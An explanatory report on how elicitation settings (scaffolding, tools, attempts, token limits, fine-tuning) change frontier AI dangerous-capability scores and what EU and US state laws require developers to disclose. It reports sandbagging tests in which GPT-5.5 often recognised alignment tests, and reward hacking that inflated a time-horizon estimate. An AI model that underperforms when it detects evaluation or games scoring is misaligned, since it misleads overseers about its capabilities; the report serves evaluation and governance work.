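# Legal requirements to disclose elicitation effort in frontier model evaluation reports

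## What elicitation is and why a low score cannot be read without it

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, test them for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide whether to release them. The results depend partly on the model and partly on elicitation, the work testers do to draw out its abilities. Laws in the European Union and three American states now govern parts of this testing process. How much these laws require developers to disclose about elicitation matters because a reader who sees only a low score cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the testers did too little to draw it out.

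### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons or cyberattacks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds psychological manipulation, AI research and development, and autonomy that could lead to humans losing control of a system. Testers cannot let a model attack a real hospital or help make a real pathogen, so they use stand-ins. These may include a cyber range, which is a practice network that the model tries to break into, or a set of laboratory questions that normally take an expert to answer.

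Developers run these tests in-house, and outside organisations run some too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes tests of the company's models by the AI evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research and by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

To decide whether to release a model, a developer compares the result with a threshold, the level of ability it considers dangerous. If the model falls short, the developer argues that release is safe because the model could not do the harm in question. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) called this an inability argument and expected early safety cases for frontier models to rest on it, with developers having to rely on safeguards instead as models grew stronger. But a developer may need safeguards against one danger while still claiming that the same model is too weak for another. A rule-out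 claim is a developer's statement that test results show a model to be below a danger threshold.

*Safety Cases* (2024) breaks the inability argument into steps. A red team, meaning people who attack a system on its owner's behalf, works out how users or the AI itself could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restricted the model. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model unable to do them could not carry out those plans either. The model must fail these tasks even after the developer has trained it to do them. The argument also requires that the training reliably brings out the ability, that the red team is about as inventive as the people who will later use the model, and that the model stays incapable as it learns or changes after release. The score doesn't show whether the training was reliable or the red team inventive enough, so a reader can judge these only from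 an account of what the testers did.

### Elicitation and its settings

Elicitation is technical work to bring out the full range of what a model can do before measuring it. METR's guidelines of March 2024 give reasons for doing this work instead of testing a model as it comes. Someone who steals a model, or downloads one that its developer has released openly, can modify it to make it more capable. Even without such access, users of a popular product will try many approaches, and it is hard to set an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling will achieve. Outside evaluators may also worry that a developer has altered a model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, which active elicitation makes harder to do.

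Under-elicitation is testing a model in a way that produces a lower score than a capable user or attacker could obtain. Testers therefore have to decide how much skill, money and time to assume a person outside the laboratory has before they can say whether they have done enough.

A report could disclose five elicitation settings:

- Scaffolding, also called a harness, is the software around a model that lets it plan, keep notes, call tools and retry. A coding assistant that runs its own program, reads the error message and tries again relies on scaffolding for that loop.
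- Tools are the other programs that the model can use. With a calculator, a model no longer has to guess at a long multiplication.
- The sampling budget is the number of attempts a model gets at each task, together with the rule for choosing the answer that counts. Someone who asks a chatbot for ten slogans and keeps the best one has used a sampling budget of ten.
- Inference compute is the computation a model may use while answering. Testers often state it as a limit on time, on cost or on tokens, the fragments of words in which a model reads and writes. A chatbot's option to think for longer raises it.
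- Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. A shop that trains a model on its old customer emails, so that it answers in the shop's own format, has fine-tuned it.

Each of these can change a score, on some tasks by a lot. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, a claim about a model's capabilities that omits them is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

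Released models refuse many harmful requests, and a refusal can count as a failure in a test, which makes a low score harder to interpret. Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse such requests.

The other complication is sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability during an evaluation. OpenAI uses the word only for strategic cases, where doing well would conflict with some objective. It reports that Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, for sandbagging by giving it reason to expect that high scores might block its deployment or lead to unlearning, the removal of an ability by further training. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly almost every time (100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task). But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning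 traces, the records of its intermediate steps, that it recognised an alignment test. Apollo found no such signs in the comparison runs. The high scores are therefore weaker evidence than they seem of how the model performs in a test it does not recognise.

### Two explanations of a low score

Suppose a model solves 2 of 40 hacking tasks. That score could result from a lack of skill or from a test that failed to draw the skill out. For example, a bug may have cut off the end of each task's instructions, or a wrongly set time limit may have stopped the runs too early.

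METR's guidelines apply this distinction by dividing failures into "spurious" and "real" ones. A spurious failure is unrelated to the model's underlying ability, and a small fix removes it. Examples include truncated instructions, refusals on ethical grounds, and an agent (a model set up to work through a task in many steps) submitting its answer unchecked with plenty of its token budget left. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a tricky technical concept, has no obvious fix. METR wants testers to fix every spurious failure and rerun the task, or else count the run as a success. Real failures may count as failures only after testers have made a good-faith effort to overcome them on a separate set of practice tasks.

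Some failures fit neither description well. An agent that checks each step very carefully may run out of tokens before it finishes, and telling it to hurry would help on that task but hurt its performance on others. METR calls these cases tradeoffs and lets testers choose how to handle them, so two honest teams could report different scores for the same model. The guidelines are also tentative. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses, and it had not yet run a full evaluation with this method or tested by experiment whether its types of failure are natural clusters.

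A single headline score omits evidence that could help explain a model's failures. Transcripts of the failed runs can show why the model failed. Results for each task can also help, since poor performance on easy tasks may point to a problem with the elicitation.

### What a failed test can rule out

Readers need much less of this background to interpret a high score. If a model breaks into the practice network, better tools or more attempts could only add to the finding. The score is a lower bound on the model's ability, so a score above the danger threshold is enough to show that the model has crossed it. A rule-out claim requires an upper bound, which means the developer has to show that nobody with realistic resources would do much better. A low score does not show that, however carefully the testers recorded it. OpenAI writes that "avoidable under-elicitation is a measurement failure"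 and wants evaluators to call a result a lower-bound estimate if performance was still improving when they had pushed elicitation as far as they could.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, supplies a formula that makes the difference visible. Take the odds that a model is dangerous. One failed attempt to draw out a harmful output multiplies those odds by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

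where q₁ is the chance that the procedure would have succeeded on a dangerous model and q₀ the chance that it would have succeeded on an acceptable one. For a simple illustration, let q₀ be zero, so that a model without the ability never succeeds, and let the reader begin at even odds. If the procedure brings out the ability nine times in ten when it is there, one failure cuts the probability that the model has it from 50% to about 9%. If the procedure works one time in ten, the probability falls only to about 47%. In both cases the published result would be that the model failed. The whole gap between 9% and 47% comes from q₁, which depends on the elicitation.

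Repeating the weak procedure adds only limited evidence. With the same numbers, 22 failures under the weak procedure provide about as much evidence as one failure under the strong procedure, but only if the runs are independent. Runs that share a broken tool or too tight a token limit tend to fail together, so later failures add almost no evidence beyond the first.

If testers can reproduce a harmful output, Kaur multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by one divided by the procedure's false-positive rate. A 5% rate therefore multiplies the odds by 20, whereas a null result on the same question barely changes them.

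Kaur argues against people who conclude from this that clean results are worthless. When 520 test prompts are used to distinguish a model that produces harmful output 1% of the time from one that does so 0.5% of the time, a clean result carries about 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed harm. If both rates are a tenth as high, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is the worse one by 0.77, which is close to no evidence. It is an open question where help with biological weapons would fall on that scale, because the rates for such harms are contested and largely unmeasured.

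High scores can mislead as well. OpenAI gives an example in which METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability) at roughly 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scoring. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Reviewers can find and remove false successes by reading the runs, but they have no runs to read for a set-up that nobody tried. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* judged in 2025 that tests were in general "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability".

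### Eliciting, reporting and publishing

A law can address this problem by imposing one or more of three separate duties on developers. It can require them to elicit well, which makes a low score more likely to be accurate. It can require them to tell a regulator how they elicited, which lets an official judge the score. It can also require them to publish that account, which lets anyone judge it.

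If the law only requires developers to elicit well, the regulator has to take a developer's word that it did so or ask for details. If the law only requires developers to report their elicitation, a developer that gave its model one attempt per task and no tools would comply by saying so. Even if the regulator receives a full account, the public may see only a summary or nothing.

A company can promise to put effort into elicitation without promising to disclose that effort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's commitment to use fine-tuning, prompt optimisation and whatever tools will maximise performance, with resources to match those of the attackers it has in mind. The assessors scored it at 75% on this point. They wanted to know what resources the company assumed those attackers to have, and how much compute went into fine-tuning. An outsider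 could not use the commitment to check the effort behind any particular score.

One reason to send some details only to a regulator is that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share, as the Singapore document points out, since they may also work for an attacker. This concern seems much stronger for a working harness or the text of a prompt than for the number of attempts or a token limit. But outside scrutiny is one of the few direct checks on a rule-out claim. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) calls for developers to document their elicitation and submit the report to independent review, along with transcripts of individual runs. METR suggests also having a second team try to beat the score. Neither check requires full publication, but a reader without access to the regulator's file depends on what the developer makes public.

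Four legal regimes matter here. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026, and developers can meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) applies from 1 January 2027. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies from the same day, though some of its main duties begin on 1 January 2028.

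## How scaffolding, tools, attempts, compute and fine-tuning change a result

The more elicitation settings can change a score, the more a reader loses when a developer leaves them out of a report. In 2026, several groups measured this effect by changing the set-up while keeping the model and tasks the same. Some changes made almost no difference, while others took a model from failing most of its tasks to solving nearly all of them.

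Suppose a developer treats a score of 20% as its danger threshold. The figure is invented, and many of the tests below involve puzzles or mathematics rather than dangerous capabilities, but a fixed threshold makes it easy to see when a different setting would change the developer's conclusion.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues (2023) surveyed improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as better prompts, tools and scaffolding. They estimated that most of these raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. The surveyed models are long out of date, so the estimates are now mainly of historical interest.

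### Scaffolding

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same games with two harnesses.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which shortens a long conversation while keeping what matters for the task.

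Those two figures also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% comes from the maximum level and the 99.9% from a lower one, called high. ARC Prize published the results for every level, which makes a fairer comparison possible:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
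| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

At low effort, the choice of harness alone would determine whether the model scores above or below a 20% threshold. Changing the reasoning effort moves the score by 45 points under the Standard harness but by only about 3 under the Provider Adapter, so a tester who had used only the Provider Adapter might conclude that effort hardly matters. The Standard runs cost between $26,000 and $50,000 at each effort level and the Provider Adapter runs cost between $17,000 and $23,500, so lower spending does not explain the lower scores.

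In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI had already traced much of its models' poor performance on these games to two features of the official harness at the time. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. That change would also move a model past a 20% threshold. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support the same conclusion.

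ARC Prize still has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because a shared interface allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. It now reports both results. Problems arise when someone uses a score from a test built for comparison to estimate the most a model can do.

Effects on programming tasks tend to be smaller. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, found that changing the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, on a set of software problems called SWE-bench Verified. Details that few people would think of as scaffolding can matter too. The developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points on a customer-service benchmark between its own programming interface and a widely used standard one. Epoch also found that some companies hosting open models returned empty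 or cut-off answers, which count as failures if nobody catches them. By contrast, when Epoch changed the prompt and the randomness of the answers on a multiple-choice science test, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that could easily have been chance.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) provides good evidence on the other side. It addresses a common suspicion that METR's simple scaffolds hold models back. A METR researcher ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code, the company's own coding product, and ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The researcher also ran GPT-5 in both Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and Triframe, a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions and picks the highest rated. The researcher then resampled the results many times to see how far luck could explain the differences.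 Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

These products are designed for a person to check in from time to time, which may explain why they did no better when left alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user. The researcher also found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, and corrected those scores.

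One way to reconcile these results is that a scaffold matters most when it leaves out something the model relies on, such as its earlier reasoning, while polishing a scaffold that already works may add little. OpenAI's results with GPT-5.5 fit this explanation, since the model did better on practice networks when the harness used compaction on long runs. But the evidence covers only a handful of models, and a reader who knows only that testers used "a scaffold" cannot tell whether it left out something the model needed or already worked well.

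### Tools

Testers vary which programs a model can call, and for some tasks the right program makes the difference between guessing and looking something up.

*Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, compared models' accuracy when they answered at once with their accuracy when they could use tools to gather evidence from a frozen collection of documents that did not contain the answers. With tools, accuracy on one family of tasks, called Faculty, rose from near zero to roughly two-thirds, crossing a 20% threshold. The gain varied a great deal between families of tasks.

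In that comparison, the models with tools could also exchange up to 50 messages, and most of them did better with 50 than with 15 or 30, so some of the improvement came from the extra messages. It is hard to test tools without allowing more messages, because a search tool is of little use to a model that has to answer immediately.

Extra tools can also fail to improve a result. For its tests on unsolved mathematics problems, Epoch AI gave models a to-do list, a way to delegate work to copies of themselves and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that neither the library nor the more elaborate agent had improved accuracy in an earlier test on a similar set of problems. They kept both in case future models could use them better.

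A capable model can also build its own tools if it can run code. When ARC Prize let Astra run code in a separate test, the model wrote programs to read the game board, search for moves and check its predictions. In longer runs it produced small software libraries for a single game. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the people in its human trials had no such help. Combined performance is usually what matters in a test for dangerous capabilities, because an attacker will have a computer. When a report lists "code execution" as a tool, that entry may also cover software the model wrote for itself during the test.

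### Attempts and the rule for counting them

The sampling budget is the one setting whose effect can be worked out with simple arithmetic. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the model that solved 2 of 40 hacking tasks (5%) has a 5% chance of solving any task on each attempt. With ten attempts per task, it would be expected to solve about 40% of the tasks at least once, and with a hundred attempts, about 99%.

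A different model might always solve the same 2 tasks and never solve the other 38. Its score would be 5% however many times the testers ran it.

| Attempts per task | Model with a 5% chance on every task | Model that always solves 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 19% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 5% |

With one attempt per task, the two models look the same. With a threshold of 20%, the verdict on the first model depends on how many attempts the testers choose, because it passes as safe at four and crosses the threshold at five. The second model never crosses it.

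The rule for counting successes matters as much as the number of attempts. The table counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the testers instead average over all attempts, both models score about 5% even after a hundred attempts. A phrase such as "we ran each task ten times" could describe either method.

Real models tend to fall between these two extremes, as Epoch AI's mathematics tests show. The benchmark contains 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports results for five models, each with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets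 and different agent set-ups, and it solved 5 problems across all attempts. Reaching that total took more than $220,000 of compute, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run.

The rise from 2 to 5 is close to what the formula predicts. If Astra had a 3% chance on every problem, three attempts at each would solve about 6 of the 68 on average. But the results for individual problems don't fit a uniform chance. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two attempts out of four, and two more in one attempt out of three. Epoch ran 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems, and none succeeded. These results don't support the formula's prediction that a hundred attempts at each problem would solve nearly the whole list.

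One of those solutions also shows how a small accounting rule can change a score. Astra solved a third problem during the benchmark run itself, at a cost of $405. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testing software measured its spending at the prices of an older model, which were about half as high. As a result, attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the costs and counted only solutions that cost $300 or less, which left 2 solved problems instead of 3. They published the limit and the correction, so a reader can choose to count the third.

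Other people and AI systems have since made progress on the same list. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a large release of proofs by OpenAI. A score of 3% under one protocol was therefore weak evidence of which problems AI would soon solve, though the later solutions do not show what Astra could have done with more money.

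A model can also have several tries within a single run. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let models submit an answer, revise it and submit again, and counted the run as a success if any submission was correct. This raised scores on all five benchmarks where they tested it, compared with counting only the first submission. The gain was 6 points on FrontierMath, which tests expert-level mathematics, and 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many subjects.

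Part of the gain from resubmission depended on feedback about whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points with this feedback and 9 points without it. The more realistic figure depends on the danger being evaluated. Someone breaking into a computer finds out at once whether an attempt worked. But a person who asks for advice on a difficult laboratory procedure may have no easy way to pick the one good answer out of ten, so a score that gives credit if any attempt succeeds could overstate the help they would get.

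Testers with a fixed amount of compute also have to choose between one long run and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs because each run had too few tokens to make progress.

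### Inference compute

A limit on tokens, time or money can end a run while the model is still making progress. This affects long tasks most, because the model has more steps to take and more mistakes to find and fix. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. It estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long task. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter in tests for dangerous capabilities.

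AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how token limits affect estimates of models' hacking time horizons at 80% reliability. For the most capable models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One recent model's estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a practice network where an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

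AISI used the 2.5-million limit because, without it, the newest models succeeded so often that their time horizons became impossible to calculate. AISI states that the limit and its simple scaffold artificially lower success rates. A reader who saw only the time horizons could easily mistake them for an estimate of what an attacker might achieve.

Even very large token limits may be too small. AISI ran models on a network called The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens and found that they were still making progress at the end. OpenAI cites an improvement of up to 59% on this network between 10 million and 100 million tokens. The evidence at the upper end is thin, though, with only five to ten runs per model.

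A token limit could determine the conclusion of an evaluation, as a hypothetical example in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's study with the security company Irregular, shows. A model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. In AISI's real tests, each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If the hypothetical model follows that pattern, it gains a little over 5 points with each doubling, so it scores about 17% at 10 million tokens and about 23% at 20 million, and crosses the 20% threshold at roughly 14 million. Two developers could test this model honestly, with limits that both sound generous, and disagree about whether it reaches the threshold.

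In AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Cost would not stop many attackers from using the higher limit, because a run at that limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. The expense falls mainly on evaluators, who have to repeat many tasks many times to get a reliable estimate.

Outside hacking the picture is more mixed. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, raised the token limits on five other benchmarks well above the usual levels and averaged the gains across six models:

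| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

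Models differ widely within the two largest averages, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. The two software benchmarks show small gains in the table because their usual limits are already high, so most of the improvement has happened before the comparison begins. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on these benchmarks when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. HealthBench's usual limit is low, but a limit hundreds of times larger still made almost no difference.

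To check whether Opus 4.5 had run short of tokens in Claude Code, METR raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success rose with spending on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. But on BOTS v1, which tests defensive cybersecurity work, the best result came from a relatively cheap run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Agents with larger budgets often spent the money on further searches after they had already missed the crucial evidence.

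AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. If so, a token limit is likely to matter more for a hacking test than for written questions about medicine. It probably also matters more for newer models. AISI found that, among models released over the past year, progress in hacking looked about 60% faster when measured with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A limit that was high enough for last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's.

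### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model itself rather than the conditions it is tested under. It can remove refusals, teach the model to use a particular scaffold, or train it on the subject of the test. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

Refusals alone could determine whether a model's score reaches a threshold. For example, a model that can solve 30% of the tasks in a test but refuses half of all requests, regardless of difficulty, would score 15%, below a 20% threshold. If further training removed the refusals, it would score 30%, even though it had learned nothing new about the subject.

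The best-known worst-case test is OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it was preparing to release. Because anyone can download and modify open-weight models, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and in cybersecurity, then compared the results with other models.

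The modified models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the capabilities available in biology but did not advance the frontier much. Fine-tuning did not reverse the verdict in this case, but testing the fine-tuned models was still necessary to support that verdict, since a test of the unmodified model would not have shown what a determined user could do after downloading it.

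It is harder to say how much of the final performance came from fine-tuning, because the biology training also involved web browsing. The finding comes from 2025 models and the particular training that OpenAI's researchers tried, and a newer model might gain more from the same effort. If a developer reports no fine-tuning, readers cannot estimate that gain.

### The largest effects and the least visible ones

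Scaffolding produced the largest gap in points, 80 on ARC-AGI-3 with low reasoning effort. Tools produced gaps nearly as large on some tasks. For hacking, the evidence is most consistent for inference compute, which increased the estimated time horizon sevenfold. Repeated attempts can in theory raise a score from 5% to 99%, but the Erdős results suggest that the gain is much smaller when a model's failures concentrate on the same tasks. The effect of fine-tuning is the hardest to rank because published tests rarely isolate it, although it may be the setting that matters most for an open-weight model.

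This order would probably change with a different set of tasks. METR's comparison of scaffolds and the medical questions in HealthBench show that a setting with a very large effect in one test can have almost none in another. The effects also don't simply add up, since a better scaffold may leave little for extra reasoning to improve.

Readers can infer almost nothing from a score alone about the scaffolding, tools, attempts, compute or fine-tuning behind it. A score of 5% could come from one attempt at each task or from the best of a hundred, and from a model with every tool or with none. There are small exceptions, such as a test of 40 tasks marked pass or fail. One attempt at each task would give a multiple of 2.5%, so an exact score of 6% would show that the testers had averaged several runs.

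Even professional readers make mistakes when the settings are missing. After Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as though the newer model accounted for the whole difference. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article by the technology news site TNW, explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter. TNW had itself published the same comparison. The figures needed to correct it were available from ARC Prize. Under the Standard harness, Astra's best score was 62.7%.

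Readers can recover some of the missing information from transcripts and results for each task, but not how a model would have performed with fine-tuning or scaffolds that nobody tried. For these, they depend on the developer to disclose which methods it left out.

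## How much elicitation the EU Code requires, and how to tell whether it was enough

Readers would need less detail about a low score if they could assume that every developer had tried hard to draw out its model's abilities. EU law partly requires that effort, but describes it mostly in words rather than numbers, so a developer and a regulator could disagree in good faith about whether a particular test met the standard.

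### Article 55 and the status of the Code

The requirement begins with Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These are roughly the most capable models on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations. Under Article 55(1), providers must evaluate these models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. The article does not mention elicitation, and a developer could not tell from it whether one attempt per task is enough.

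The detailed guidance on elicitation is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (the Code, for short), one of three chapters of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that developers can use the Code to show they comply with the Act.

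Adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, however, according to the objectives in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. The European Commission could therefore find that a developer followed the Code but still breached Article 55. In practice, it plans to focus on whether signatories keep their commitments under the Code, according to its *General FAQ*.

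As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has made the same promises about elicitation as the others. Meta declined to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

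Article 55 still binds Meta, even though Meta is outside the Code. A developer that stays outside must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission expects it to explain how its measures meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's and accounting for any gaps. The developer may also receive more requests for information and model access. Meta could therefore argue for a different way of eliciting, but it would probably have to justify the differences from the Code. A signatory can withdraw at any time and would then be in the same position.

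### The wording of the standard

In Appendix 3.2, which contains the main promise about elicitation, signatories commit to running their evaluations with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques will minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for example by sandbagging. The Code's definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms.

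The appendix lists examples of what testers can do: adapting test-time compute (another name for inference compute), rate limits, scaffolding and tools, and carrying out fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Of the five elicitation settings, only the sampling budget is missing. Rate limits affect the number of attempts only indirectly, by capping how many requests someone can send in a given period.

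These examples follow the words "such as", which may matter in a dispute. Under the Code's glossary, whatever follows the word "including" is a minimum, but the drafters did not use that word here. A developer that skipped fine-tuning could therefore argue that it had not broken its commitments, provided its other techniques reached the state of the art. The Commission could reply that signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, and that testers who never fine-tune a model have done little to minimise sandbagging. That reply seems stronger if the model shows signs of recognising tests.

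The glossary's definition of model elicitation helps determine how much work the standard requires. It covers technical work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities and other relevant properties, so that testers can accurately measure the full range "that can likely be attained". The word "likely" limits the duty, so testers need not find a trick that almost nobody would discover.

The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is whatever the providers of these models accept as the best methods at the time. This difference stops developers from lowering the standard together. If every large developer tested hacking with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and regarded that as the best method available, it would be best practice. But AISI has published results with 50 million and 100 million tokens,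 which would be good evidence that the state of the art was higher.

The standard still depends on what the field knows rather than on what the model can do. If nobody has yet found the harness that suits a new model, a developer can meet the standard and still miss much of the model's ability. It is also unclear whether one company's secret technique counts as the forefront for its competitors. METR's comparison suggests that a simple set-up can sometimes be close to the state of the art, since the companies' own coding products did no better than METR's simple scaffolds.

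One of the Code's recitals, the statements of principle before its commitments, allows a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out a systemic risk. That makes sense for a model that is weak at everything. If a model cannot write a working program, testers don't need an elaborate harness to show that it cannot run a cyberattack. Near a danger threshold, the exception is circular, because testers cannot use a weak method to show that a stronger one would have found nothing.

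The Code sets two minimums, whatever the state of the art is. Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" in the risk scenario, meaning the people who might use the model to cause that harm. They must also match the way the developer expects people to use the model, for example by giving it equivalent scaffolding and tools. Expected use includes AI systems that the developer plans to build around the model, as well as systems that already use similar models, if the developer knows about them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own model.

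### Both minimums in one cyberattack scenario

Suppose a developer plans to sell access to a model as a coding agent, without releasing the model itself. In one of the developer's risk scenarios, a criminal gang uses the model to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom. In the developer's first test, the model works in a simple loop on a practice network, with 2.5 million tokens and one attempt per task. It refuses some tasks and scores below the danger threshold.

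To match the gang, the developer needs some idea of what the gang can do. The Code sets no budget for misuse actors, but its security rules, which cover model theft, describe a non-state attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The developer could reasonably use that description for the gang.

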